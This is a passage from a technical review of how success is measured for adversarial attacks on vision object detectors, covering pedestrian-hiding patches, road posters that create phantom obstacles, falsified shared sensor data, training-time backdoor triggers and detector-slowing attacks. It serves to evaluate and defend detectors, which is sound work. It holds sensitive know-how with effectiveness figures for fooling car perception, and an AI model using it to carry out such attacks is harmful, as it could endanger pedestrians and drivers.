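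The three scores agree on YOLO v2 itself, where P3A ranks first and T-SEA second. But P3A can also look stronger by mAP than by PASR. On INRIA, with patches made for YOLO v5, P3A lowered mAP further than T-SEA did (to 34.2% versus 55.7%) but hid someone in fewer images (21.7% versus 28.4%).

Random noise is a useful control because it has no adversarial pattern, yet its PASR is between 16% and 23% on the eight detectors compared. Against YOLO v5, P3A's score of 35.7% looks less impressive beside the 22.1% for random noise.

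In a road test, a pedestrian with an A4 print on the chest stood still while a car approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. With the patch P3A, the detector missed the person for up to 2.3 seconds in a row, over roughly the last 4 metres. With three other patches, it missed the person for at most 0.4 seconds in a row, and with a blank sheet of paper it found the person reliably. The approach takes about 10 seconds at that speed, so even with P3A the detector must have found the person in at least a few earlier frames, and braking software might have reacted to those.

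### Other rules for the same kind of attack

Three other studies show how much the rules vary. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), Zhu, Liu and colleagues used aluminium stickers to hide cars from a detector that works on infrared images. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues mounted flat screens on a parked car and filmed it from 4 metres away. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues studied cooperative perception, in which vehicles and roadside units share sensor data. In their attack, one participant sends false data that makes a neighbour's detector miss real objects.

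| | Pedestrian patches (PASR) | Infrared stickers | Screens on a car | Cooperative perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | image | car | video frame | object |
| IoU rule | no overlap with any box | no box with IoU of 0.5 | none | no match at IoU of 0.5, seen from above |
| Confidence rule | only boxes above the detector's threshold count | threshold of 0.6 | threshold of 0.5 | most confident boxes match first |
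| Class rule | none in the formula | car | no "car" anywhere in the frame | all objects together, or vehicles only, depending on the dataset |
| Denominator | images with a person detected when clean | all cars | all frames | objects detected when clean |

Hoory and colleagues judge an attack by whether the detector reports a car, regardless of where in the frame. An attack therefore fails if the detector misses the target but finds another car in the background. It also succeeds if the detector draws a perfect box around the target but labels it "truck", although a driving system would probably treat a truck much like a car. The team noticed this labelling problem and made new patches to prevent the labels "car", "bus" and "truck". In footage covering a quarter circle around the car, the original patches succeeded in 80% of frames under the first rule, and the new ones succeeded in 72% under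 a stricter rule that counts any of the three labels as a detection. Because the patches differ, the 8-point gap does not measure the effect of the class rule alone.

The confidence threshold can matter even more. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports success rates for the same detectors at several thresholds. On YOLO11s, the rate rose from 67.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7. On a small version of Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text, it rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. The same threshold also isn't equivalent across detectors, because their confidence scales differ.

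*DisPatch* (2025), a study of a defence against patches, sets the confidence threshold at 0.9 for its real-world tests, on the grounds that a detector should be highly confident about people in plain view. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) warns that success at a high threshold may fall sharply when the threshold drops slightly, so it plots the success rate over the full range of thresholds. A carmaker can then read off the rate at the threshold its cars use.

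### One lost detection, several scores

The four-car scene from the first section shows how the denominator changes the result. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector finds three of the four cars and also reports a false one. If an attack removes the most confident detection, at 0.95, the detector misses two cars, one of which it had already missed before the attack.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
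|---|---|---|
| Misses among all cars | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| Misses among cars detected when clean | 1 / 3 | 33% |
| Rise in the miss rate | 2/4 − 1/4 | 25 points |

If the scorer treats the detector's output on the clean image as the ground truth, as Cao and colleagues do, the four reference boxes include the false one and leave out the car that the detector never found. Losing one of the four boxes gives an ASR of 25%. PASR counts the whole image as a success, provided that no other box touches the lost car.

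Now suppose the attack leaves a poor box on the car, with an IoU of 0.3 and the original confidence of 0.95. The car still counts as hidden under the 0.5 rule, so the three results in the table stay the same, but the attack fails under PASR.

Average precision (AP), by contrast, makes an attack that leaves a poor box on the car look stronger than one that erases the detection. AP is 0.6875 on the clean image, 0.417 if the detection disappears completely, and 0.25 if the poor box stays, because that box counts as a very confident false positive. This is how T-SEA can come second by mAP and last by PASR.

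### Is any overlap enough?

A box around someone's head and shoulders still indicates that a person is there, so PASR rightly separates this case from a complete miss. Cao and colleagues also claim that any overlap with the person would make the car drive cautiously, but they did not test this with braking software.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but shifted sideways, so that the two overlap by a strip only one pixel wide. Their IoU is 100 / 7,900, or about 0.01. Almost all of the predicted box covers the space beside the pedestrian, but PASR still counts the pedestrian as detected. A box on the right person can also give the car the wrong distance. If the system judges distance by box height, a box half as tall as it should be would place the person about twice as far away.

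PASR can also miss a successful attack when people stand close together. If a child stands next to an adult and their true boxes overlap slightly, a correct box around the adult also overlaps the child's. PASR then does not count the child as hidden, even if the detector misses the child completely. Braking for the adult would protect both while they stay together, but not if the child steps into the road alone. The formula ignores class, so a box labelled "bicycle" would have the same effect. Matching each predicted box to at most one person, as the VOC challenge did, would solve the problem of neighbours. A low minimum IoU, such as 0.1, would exclude the slivers of overlap.

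Scoring by image makes PASR more lenient, because hiding one person is enough for the image to count as a success. If each of five pedestrians in an image has a 10% chance of being hidden, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is hidden is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. *DETOUR* (2026), which studies attacks planted in a detector during training, counts an image as a "global disappearance" only if the detector finds none of the objects in it. With the same five pedestrians, the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* avoids the issue by using images that contain only one person.

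PASR's two unusual features, the no-overlap rule and scoring by image, therefore have opposite effects on the score. For a given set of people, the no-overlap rule never counts more of them as hidden than the 0.5 rule does. When PASR exceeds ASR, as it does for random noise on Faster R-CNN (23.1% against 17.0%), the excess must come from scoring by image. For T-SEA on the same detector, PASR is lower than ASR, so the no-overlap rule outweighs the effect of scoring by image. Averaging A(b) over people as well as over images would show how much each feature contributes.

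Cao and colleagues defend scoring by image by pointing out that missing a single pedestrian can be fatal. They cite a US rule on automatic emergency braking that, by their account, demands a 100% pass rate in a mandated test. But such a test checks whether a car responds to a pedestrian in its path, while PASR gives the same weight to a distant person on the pavement. PASR is also measured with a patch on everyone in the picture, whereas a real attacker might put one on only one person. The score is best suited to checking whether an image contains any complete miss. A rate per person is more informative about the risk to a particular pedestrian who wears a patch.

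### What to divide by

Dividing by all objects gives the share that a car would miss for any reason, which is what matters to someone crossing the road. As with the stop-sign videos, this share includes the detector's ordinary failures, but Zhu and colleagues publish a control that shows how common those are. In their test on real cars with the engine running, Faster R-CNN missed 91.49% of the cars with adversarial stickers, 6.21% with randomly shaped stickers and 0.66% with none, so ordinary failures explain very little of the attack's result. Ordinary failures were more common in their simulated images, where YOLOv3 missed 86.52% with adversarial stickers, 50.00% with random ones and 25.15% with none.

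REAP avoids this problem by counting only signs that the detector found without a patch. Wang and colleagues similarly divide by the number of objects detected without an attack. They also publish the share of objects found before and after each attack, so readers can calculate the other two measures. They attacked systems for combining shared data, including HEAL and CodeFilling.

| Attack and target | Misses, all objects | Misses, objects detected when clean | Rise in the miss rate |
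|---|---|---|---|
| New attack on HEAL | 78.5% | 75.7% | 66.9 points |
| New attack on CodeFilling | 26.5% | 18.2% | 16.4 points |
| Standard attack on CodeFilling | 15.9% | 6.5% | 5.8 points |

The choice between the first two measures hardly matters for the strong attack on HEAL. For the weak attack in the last row, the first measure is more than twice the second because CodeFilling already missed 10.1% of the objects without an attack.

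This denominator makes detectors hard to compare, because each one is tested only on the pedestrians it found without the attack. Suppose one detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians and loses 18 of them under attack, while another finds only 10 and loses 1. The attack success rate is 20% for the first and 10% for the second, so the second looks more robust, even though it misses 91 pedestrians under attack and the first misses 28. The 10 it found were probably also the easiest to see. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* deliberately makes a similar selection, using about 120 pedestrians that the detector was most confident about. Because the detector finds all of them without the attack, all three measures agree, but the result is weak evidence about people who are harder to see.

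The rise in the miss rate, which Yuan and Zhang call attack gain, measures how much danger the attack adds, but it can never exceed the share of objects that the detector found without the attack, so a poor detector can seem hard to attack. New detections also offset lost ones. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes pedestrians whom the detector found only in the attacked video, although the attack had not changed their part of the picture. Their scores had probably been just below the threshold. If an attack hides five people and five others cross the threshold, the rise is zero, but the rate over people detected without the attack still includes all five losses. Readers can calculate all three measures if a study records whether the detector found each person with and without the attack.

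## Objects that are not there: how created detections are counted

Researchers can score a hide attack against the true objects in an image, but a create attack has no such denominator, because it removes no true boxes and a detector can report false objects in an unlimited number of places. The early stop-sign experiments avoided this problem by counting video frames filmed where there was no stop sign. Street images, however, are full of cars and pedestrians, and detectors report false ones even without an attack.

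### Three measures

Call a prediction a false box if its confidence is above the threshold and it matches no true object. Two measures count these boxes wherever they appear:

false detections per image = false boxes / images

false share = false boxes / all predicted boxes

A third measure applies when the attacker wants a particular object at a particular place. For attempt k, let c be the chosen class, gₖ the intended box and τ the required IoU:

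h(k) = 1 if some predicted box d has class c and IoU(d, gₖ) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

placed success = (1 / K) × Σ h(k)

K is the number of attempts, so placed success has a clear denominator, which the experimenter chooses.

The false share is 1 minus precision, so it also rises when real detections disappear. In the scene of four cars, one of the four predictions above a confidence of 0.5 is false, a share of 25%. If a hide attack removes two of the three correct boxes, the share rises to 50% even though the attack added no false boxes. The false share also flattens out under a strong attack. In an image with five correct boxes, increasing the number of false boxes from 45 to 95 raises the share only from 90% to 95%.

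The average number of created detections per image keeps rising as an attack adds more boxes, but it doesn't show how they are spread across images. An attack that adds 20 boxes to one image in ten raises the average by 2, and so does an attack that adds two boxes to every image. The second attack is probably more dangerous for a car, because software can more easily dismiss an object that appears only occasionally.

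Some studies use a different denominator. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested patches that make a shop's detector report products that are not there. They divide the number of false detections of the chosen product by the number of real products in the image. With one patch per image, a single false detection therefore scores 1.0 if the image contains one real product but 0.2 if it contains five, although the attack has worked equally well. In their digital tests, adversarial patches scored 0.20 to 0.48 and random noise scored at most 0.02, so ordinary false alarms contributed little.

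### Hallucinations in simulated street scenes

Armory is a software framework for testing machine-learning models under attack. Its developers publish baseline results on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Armory Library's *metrics package* sorts the true objects into three groups and counts the false boxes separately:

- The true positive rate is the share of true objects that have a box with sufficient IoU, sufficient confidence and the correct label.
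- The misclassification rate is the share that have such a box with the wrong label.
- The disappearance rate is 1 minus the other two rates.
- Hallucinations per image are the confident boxes that do not reach the IoU threshold with any true object, divided by the number of images.

Unlike the VOC rules, this definition does not count duplicate boxes on the same car as false detections. But if an attack leaves a confident, badly fitting box on a car, Armory counts the error as both a disappearance and a hallucination.

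In the first row of Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, the undefended detector reports 3.97 hallucinations, or false objects, per image before any attack. Compressing the images with JPEG as a defence lowers this to 3.48 (the figure after the slash in the table) but raises the disappearance rate from 19% to 22%.

The attack in that row, a patch called Robust DPatch, changes the pair to 4.48/3.65. The patch adds only about one false box for every two images, although the raw figure of 4.48 looks like a strong create attack. The next table shows the undefended results for this patch and a stronger one, Adversarial Patch. Each cell gives the value without the attack, then with it.

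| Input, patch and number of images | Disappearance | Hallucinations per image | Misclassification | True positives | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, Robust DPatch, 31 | 19% → 27% | 3.97 → 4.48 | 6% → 6% | 75% → 67% | 0.76 → 0.68 |
| Camera, Adversarial Patch, 31 | 19% → 32% | 3.97 → 22.16 | 6% → 5% | 75% → 62% | 0.76 → 0.54 |
| Camera, Adversarial Patch, 20 | 16% → 40% | 4.10 → 42.55 | 3% → 3% | 82% → 57% | 0.79 → 0.38 |
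| Camera and depth, Adversarial Patch, 20 | 3% → 21% | 1.00 → 22.55 | 3% → 4% | 94% → 75% | 0.90 → 0.50 |

Adversarial Patch hides and creates objects at the same time, so neither the disappearance rate nor the hallucination count fully describes its effect. The hallucination count is also unstable. With the same settings, the patch adds about 18 false boxes per image on one set of street scenes and 38 on the other. These averages cover only 20 or 31 images, so a few unusual scenes can change them a lot, and a difference of several boxes between two defences would mean little.

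The last two rows also show why the starting value matters. Adversarial Patch adds 38 false boxes per image to the camera-only detector and 22 to the detector that also uses depth. But it multiplies the number of false boxes by 10 for the camera-only detector and by 23 for the depth detector, which makes the depth detector look weaker. The added number is the better guide to what a car would have to handle, since a detector that starts with almost no false boxes can show a large multiple after a small rise.

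In *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) used the same four measures on CARLA images, with both thresholds at 0.5. Their attack raised hallucinations from 0.81 to 7.2 per image, while the disappearance rate rose only from 43.7% to 44.9%. Judged by hiding alone, the patch would have seemed almost harmless. The mAP fell from 44.7% to 19.3%. False boxes lower AP only if they rank above at least one correct box, so many of the hallucinations must have had higher confidence than correct boxes.

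The high disappearance rate without an attack is partly due to faulty labels, because Feng and colleagues found many small ground-truth boxes with no object in them. Their text defines hallucinations per image as a percentage of predicted boxes, but the results are evidently counts. Reading 7.2 as a percentage would wrongly imply that almost 93% of the predicted boxes were on real objects.

### One false box anywhere in the image

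*DETOUR*, the study of attacks planted during training, reduces the count to a yes or no for each image. The attacker activates the planted behaviour by inserting a trigger, a picture of a mug. For an image x with the trigger in it:

G(x) = 1 if some predicted box d has IoU(d, b) < τ for every true box b, and 0 otherwise

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images with G(x) = 1. In the targeted version, the false box must also have the class the attacker chose. With the trigger in the top-left corner, the targeted attack succeeded in 100% of images and the untargeted one in 99.7%. Averaged over positions across the whole image, the rates were 99.6% for the targeted attack and 96.9% for the untargeted one.

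Neither formula requires the phantom to appear at an intended place, and neither subtracts the false boxes that the detector produces anyway, which could inflate the result. If Armory's 3.97 hallucinations per image were scattered independently, about 98% of its clean images would contain at least one, and the untargeted formula would count them all as successes without any attack.

*DETOUR* gives no success rate for clean images, but its comparison with an older attack, BadNets, suggests an upper limit on how often ordinary false boxes would count as successes. The untargeted BadNets attack succeeded in 100% of images with the trigger in the corner used during training, but in only 58% when averaged over all positions. Unless the trigger suppresses ordinary false boxes, those boxes alone can't account for successes in more than 58% of images. For the targeted attack, the limit is 27%. Each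 attack produces its own altered detector, so these limits may not apply exactly to DETOUR, but they make it unlikely that ordinary false boxes explain its near-perfect rates.

### AdvRoad: a phantom at a chosen place on the road

An attacker who wants a car to brake needs a false object in front of it. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests AdvRoad, a method for making posters that resemble the road surface and are designed to make 3D detectors report false objects. These detectors use camera images to place boxes in the space around the car, in metres. In the digital tests, the team added 2-by-4-metre posters to real street images from the nuScenes dataset, 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car. They used 1,000 frames with two poster positions each, for 2,000 attempts.

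An attempt succeeds if the centre of some predicted box lies close enough to the centre of the poster:

ASR(r) = attempts with a predicted box less than r metres from the poster's centre / all attempts

The team reports the rate for r = 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 metres and keeps every prediction with a confidence above 0.1. They chose distance over IoU because a detected obstacle can make a car react even if its size or orientation is wrong.

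They tested BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, each with two backbones, ResNet50 and Swin Transformer. They also recorded how often a detection fell near the same positions with no poster, with a random pattern and with a flat photograph of a vehicle. All columns except the last use the 2.0-metre rule.

| Detector | No poster | Random pattern | Vehicle photo | AdvRoad | AdvRoad, 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
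| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 23.3% |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 28.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 17.7% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 15.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 8.2% |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 8.9% |

Without a poster, a detection falls near the chosen place in at most 1.5% of attempts, partly because the team avoided positions that overlap real objects. Ordinary false alarms therefore explain almost none of the result, whereas they would explain more of a count over the whole image. The photograph of a vehicle is a more demanding control. On BEVDet4D with ResNet50, it does nearly as well as AdvRoad (45.1% against 49.1%), so AdvRoad's main advantage there is that drivers are less likely to notice its poster.

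The distance rule also changes which detector looks more robust. At 2.0 metres, AdvRoad succeeds more often on BEVFormer with ResNet50 (44.5%) than on BEVDet4D with Swin (39.1%). At 0.5 metres the order reverses, with 8.2% on BEVFormer and 15.7% on BEVDet4D.

For the physical test, the team trained a detector for their own camera and surroundings and printed a poster on banner fabric. The phantom appeared in 49.4% of 344 attempts in sunlight, 28.3% of 276 in shade and 19.5% of 292 indoors. The rate was 40.2% with a wrinkled poster and 43.8% with a partly covered one. The effect therefore persists after printing and under different lighting. These rates are harder to interpret than the digital ones because the table of physical results includes neither a rate for bare road nor the distance rule used. Because the team tested their own detector, the rates also do not apply directly to a production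 car.

### How close is close enough

Measuring the same phantom by IoU and by distance can give very different results. The table below shows the IoU of two boxes, each 2 by 4 metres seen from above and with the same orientation, as the predicted box moves away from the intended one.

| Offset | IoU if shifted lengthwise | IoU if shifted sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 m | 0.60 | 0.33 |
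| 1.5 m | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 2.0 m | 0.33 | 0 |

A phantom just inside AdvRoad's 2.0-metre limit may have no overlap with the poster. Under an IoU threshold of 0.5, a sideways error of 1 metre already counts as a failure. For braking, a lengthwise error of 2 metres may hardly matter, but the same error sideways may move the phantom out of the car's lane. A good location rule would therefore treat the two directions differently.

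*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) shows how much the IoU threshold alone can change a result. In its attack on collaborative perception, one vehicle shares false sensor data that moves another car's detected box 0.5 to 2.0 metres to a chosen position. The car is real, but created detections raise the same scoring problem. The first three rows use simulated traffic and the last uses recordings from real roads.

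| System | Success at IoU above 0.5 | Success at IoU above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 75.0% | 34.0% |
| V2VNet | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| CoBEVT | 93.3% | 54.7% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 76.0% | 46.0% |

The stricter threshold lowers the success rate for the same detections by 30 to 41 percentage points. It can also change how versions of an attack compare. Against CoBEVT, the full attack beats a simpler version 93.3% to 77.3% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but both score 54.7% at 0.7. The full attack's extra component puts more boxes roughly in the right place, but doesn't increase the number placed precisely.

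Because the shifts are small, a detection that has not moved may already overlap the target. If an attacker wants to shift the box around a 2-metre-wide car sideways by 0.5 metres, the original box has an IoU of 0.60 with the target and would count as a success at a threshold of 0.5 with no attack. Zhang and colleagues used a weaker attack for comparison, which left the average overlap in simulated traffic almost unchanged. It still counted as a success in 9% to 15% of cases at 0.5, but in less than 1% at 0.7. The stricter threshold therefore gives a cleaner measure of control over the box. An attack that creates a car on an empty road does not have this problem, since no real detection overlaps the target beforehand.

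### A phantom in the lane and one in the sky

Counting false boxes per image gives each one the same weight. If one patch creates a false pedestrian 10 metres ahead in the lane and another creates 40 false cars in the sky, the second patch's count is 40 times higher, although it probably does less harm. The software that processes the detections may discard a car in the sky because it is not on the road, but it has no such reason to ignore the pedestrian.

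Armory's clean images are another example. At 30 frames per second, four hallucinations per image would add up to more than 400,000 false boxes per hour. A car could not drive if it braked for each one, so most would have to be irrelevant to its path or disappear in later processing. The published average does not show how many of the 38 boxes that Adversarial Patch adds would be equally harmless.

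Created boxes also differ in size. Na and colleagues found that a patch in the background produced boxes limited to about the size of the patch, while a patch overlapping a real product could produce boxes of realistic size. They suggest that a defender could detect an attack from implausible box sizes. On a road, a false car the size of a small poster might likewise look too small for its position, but a count per image would treat it the same as a false car of realistic size.

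A count of false boxes would better reflect the danger if it included only those in the car's path and subtracted those that appear there without an attack. Placed success does this for one chosen position, but it leaves out phantoms elsewhere in the lane. Neither measure accounts for how long a phantom lasts. Wang, He and colleagues point out that a driving system is likely to treat an object seen in only one or two frames as sensor noise, yet their success rate scores each attempt separately. If the 344 attempts in sunlight were video frames, the 170 successes could be one phantom that lasts almost 6 seconds at 30 frames per second, or one that flickers and never lasts long enough for the car to brake.

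## One benchmark for digital attacks: what mAP shows and what it misses

Earlier studies defined success differently, so Winter and colleagues ran four digital attacks with different aims on the same seven detectors and scored them all in the same way. Their general score is mAP, which works for any attack but doesn't show whether the detector missed objects, mislabelled them or detected objects that weren't there.

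### Four attacks on seven detectors

The team tested seven detectors trained on COCO (YOLOv3, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, FCOS, DETR and DINO). They used the VOC2007 test set, whose 20 classes also appear in COCO, and required an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match. Without an attack, mAP ranged from 75.8% for YOLOv3 to 89.6% for DINO, a modern transformer-based detector.

All four attacks change pixels across the whole image:

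- CAA and EBAD are mislabel attacks.
- OSFD aims only to make the output wrong, so it can cause misses, false boxes and wrong classes at once.
- Phantom Sponges is a create attack.

Phantom Sponges adds the same pattern to every image, whereas the other three attacks compute a new change for each one. On the team's graphics card, EBAD needed 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 0.03 seconds, so only Phantom Sponges could keep up with live video from a moving car. The results for the other three still reveal weaknesses in the detectors.

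The benchmark has no hide attack, because the team found no recent one that changes the whole image and has public code. They left out physical attacks because lighting and camera angle are hard to standardise. They also left out patches, because the size of a patch isn't comparable to a faint change spread over the whole image. The VOC images are everyday photographs, not driving scenes.

### Separating location from class

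Winter and colleagues add two scores to mAP. The first, AP_loc, is average precision calculated after merging all classes into one. A car labelled "bus" still counts as found, so AP_loc reflects whether the detector puts boxes in the right places. The second is the classification success ratio (CSR), the share of true objects that the detector finds with the right class:

CSR = Σ TP_c / N

TP_c is the number of true positives in class c, and N is the number of true objects across all classes. For each true object, the scorer takes the most confident box with a high enough IoU and checks its class.

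The scene of four cars shows how the scores respond to different errors. The detector finds three of the cars, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, and makes one false detection with a confidence of 0.60.

| Change to the scene | AP for "car" | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.75 |
| Most confident detection disappears | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.50 |
| Most confident detection becomes "truck" | 0.417 | 0.6875 | 0.50 |

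AP is the same whether the attack hides the car or mislabels it, but AP_loc falls only when the box disappears. CSR's denominator includes every true object, so a hidden object lowers CSR as much as a mislabelled one, although the team describes CSR as independent of localisation failures. Dividing instead by the number of objects that have a well-placed box of any class would isolate the classification errors. Without that change, CSR is informative mainly when read together with AP_loc.

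The next table gives the scores for YOLOv3. CAA and EBAD use a strength setting of 30, and the team generated the CAA attacks using YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together.

| Attack | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| EBAD, aimed at YOLOv3 | 19.3% | 64.1% | 42.0% |
| OSFD, made on Faster R-CNN | 22.4% | 23.9% | 49.1% |
| CAA | 6.0% | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 25.6% |
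| Phantom Sponges, made on YOLOv3 | 63.7% | 71.6% | 76.0% |

EBAD cuts CSR by 51.0% but AP_loc by only 19.5%, so YOLOv3 still finds most objects but gives many the wrong class. OSFD made on Faster R-CNN leaves a similar mAP but cuts AP_loc by 70.0% and CSR by only 42.8%. A car that brakes for any obstacle in its lane would probably cope better with EBAD than with OSFD, although EBAD lowers mAP slightly more.

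The two new scores also suggest that OSFD, when made on YOLOv3, causes that detector both to miss many objects and to output many wrong boxes. YOLOv3 still finds and correctly classifies 25.6% of the objects, so its AP_loc would be at least about 25% if it output few false boxes. The actual AP_loc is 5.2%, so false, duplicate or badly placed boxes must outnumber the correct ones by about four to one or more on average. Counting only missed objects would overlook these wrong boxes.

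The published AP_loc and CSR results for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are unsafe to use because the two rows are identical to the last decimal, although the detectors' mAP results differ widely. For example, CAA lowers mAP by 41.2% for FCOS and 15.8% for Mask R-CNN. The duplicated row probably belongs to FCOS, though only a corrected table could confirm this. Without an attack, AP_loc is slightly higher than mAP for every other detector. If the row belonged to Mask R-CNN, that detector's AP_loc would be 81.6%, below its mAP of 86.9%.

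### Phantoms that barely lower average precision

Phantom Sponges lowers the mAP of YOLOv3 by only 16.0%, less than any other attack in the benchmark. This could mean that the attack is weak, but average precision can also fail to register phantoms. Here is the scene of four cars again, with the number of false boxes that a car would act on at a confidence threshold of 0.25:

| Change to the scene | AP | Ratio to the original AP | False boxes above 0.25 |
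|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6875 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Most confident detection disappears | 0.417 | 0.61 | 1 |
| One phantom at 0.99 | 0.483 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Ten phantoms at 0.58 | 0.554 | 0.81 | 11 |
| Ten phantoms at 0.30 | 0.6875 | 1.00 | 11 |

The effect on AP again depends on where the phantoms rank. With one phantom at a confidence of 0.99, precision is 1/2 when the first car is found, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third. Interpolation raises the 1/2 to the later 2/3, so AP is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.483. Ten phantoms at 0.58 rank below the two most confident cars and affect only the precision at the third. Phantoms at 0.30 rank below all three cars, so even a thousand of them would leave AP at 0.6875, although a vehicle using a confidence threshold of 0.25 would receive them all.

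The attack in *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) is likely to produce low-ranking phantoms. It is designed to slow a detector down by giving it too many candidate boxes to sort through. Any candidate with a confidence above the threshold of 0.25 adds processing time, so phantoms with a much higher confidence would not slow the detector more.

The team therefore didn't use mAP to judge the attack. They counted the candidates above 0.25 before the detector removed duplicates, timed the detector, and measured the share of the originally detected objects that it still found. On driving images, a version that tries to preserve the real detections raised the number of candidates for YOLOv5 from about 80 to 9,000 per image, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. A more aggressive version produced 19,200 candidates, but the detector found only 18% of the original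 objects. On video, it raised the processing time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, a delay that no accuracy score includes, and cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.34 metres in 24.7 milliseconds and 0.86 metres in 62.2.

The class average can also dilute the effect of phantoms. Shapira and colleagues mostly made the detector report false cars. In VOC, mAP averages 20 class scores, and false cars can lower only one of them. If all classes started with the same AP, even a car AP of zero would lower mAP by only about 5%. AP_loc avoids this problem by merging the classes, but it still doesn't capture phantoms with low confidence.

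It is unclear how many phantoms Winter and colleagues produced. They attribute the small fall in CSR (11.4%) to Phantom Sponges preserving real detections, but they used the settings of the aggressive version, which is not designed to preserve them. With the same settings on VOC images, Shapira and colleagues found 18,200 candidates per image, and YOLOv5 detected only 3.7% of the original objects. The two results may differ because the studies used different versions of YOLO, and because the 3.7% excludes correct boxes with confidence below 0.25, which CSR may include. But the pattern may also have worked poorly on the benchmark's YOLOv3. mAP fell more on four other detectors (by 17.2% to 19.1%) than on YOLOv3, even though the team had used YOLOv3 to create the attack, so some of the damage may come simply from degrading the picture. A count of phantoms per image would show whether the attack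 had worked.

### What a transfer result can support

OSFD appears to reduce mAP severely on most of the detectors, but not on DINO. The table gives the fall in mAP as a percentage of the score without an attack. The column headings name the source model, the detector the team used to make the attack.

| Tested detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.3% | 70.4% | 67.3% |
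| Faster R-CNN | 90.7% | 95.7% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% |
| FCOS | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| DETR | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| YOLOX | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Each of the three source models loses the most mAP to the attack generated with it. DINO, YOLOX, FCOS and DETR were not used as source models, so their results all come from transfer attacks. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why DINO and YOLOX look robust.

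The drop in DINO's mAP depends heavily on the source model used to make the attack. OSFD made on YOLOv3 lowers it by 27.3%, which the team gives in the text as the largest drop, but OSFD made on Mask R-CNN lowers it by 40.2%. Mask R-CNN and DINO both use a Swin transformer backbone in this benchmark, and that similarity may make the attack stronger.

DETR's results fit poorly with the team's conclusion that attacks made on convolutional networks transfer poorly to transformers. DETR is also a transformer-based detector, but OSFD lowers its mAP by about 90%, and both mislabel attacks damage it more than they damage FCOS, which is purely convolutional. DINO is newer than DETR, has a much larger backbone and starts with a higher score, and the benchmark can't separate the effects of these differences.

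*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) attacked DINO directly, with white-box access. The attack reduced the COCO average of a version with the same Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 1.44. Random noise of the same maximum size left it at 56.2, so noise alone doesn't explain the drop. The study used different images and a stricter score than Winter and colleagues, but these differences are too small to explain a fall of 97% here and at most 40% in their study. DINO therefore isn't robust in the worst case, even though it withstood the transferred attacks in the benchmark.

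Even a white-box attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case performance. Jayasundara and colleagues tried four versions of their attack on DINO, which scored 1.44, 1.59, 4.73 and 9.22. Testing only the weakest version would have given a score more than six times the lowest.

Attacks can also do much more damage when they transfer between related detectors. When Jayasundara and colleagues made an attack on DETR and tried it on a smaller DINO with the same ResNet-50 backbone, the score fell from 49.2 to 12.2, a 75% drop. An attacker without access to DINO could therefore do more damage than the transferred attacks in the benchmark.

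### When a small change of target ruins an attack

Winter and colleagues tested two attacks that they left out of the main benchmark, and these show how fragile a result can be. The first is *TOG*, the 2020 family of attacks with hide, create and mislabel versions. They tried it on two implementations of YOLOv3, one from TOG's own code and one from MMDetection, the software library they used for the benchmark.

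| TOG version | mAP, TOG's YOLOv3 | mAP, MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72% | 75.84% |
| Untargeted | 1.88% | 59.47% |
| Hide | 17.22% | 66.87% |
| Create | 37.09% | 68.15% |
| Mislabel, second most likely class | 20.53% | 70.24% |
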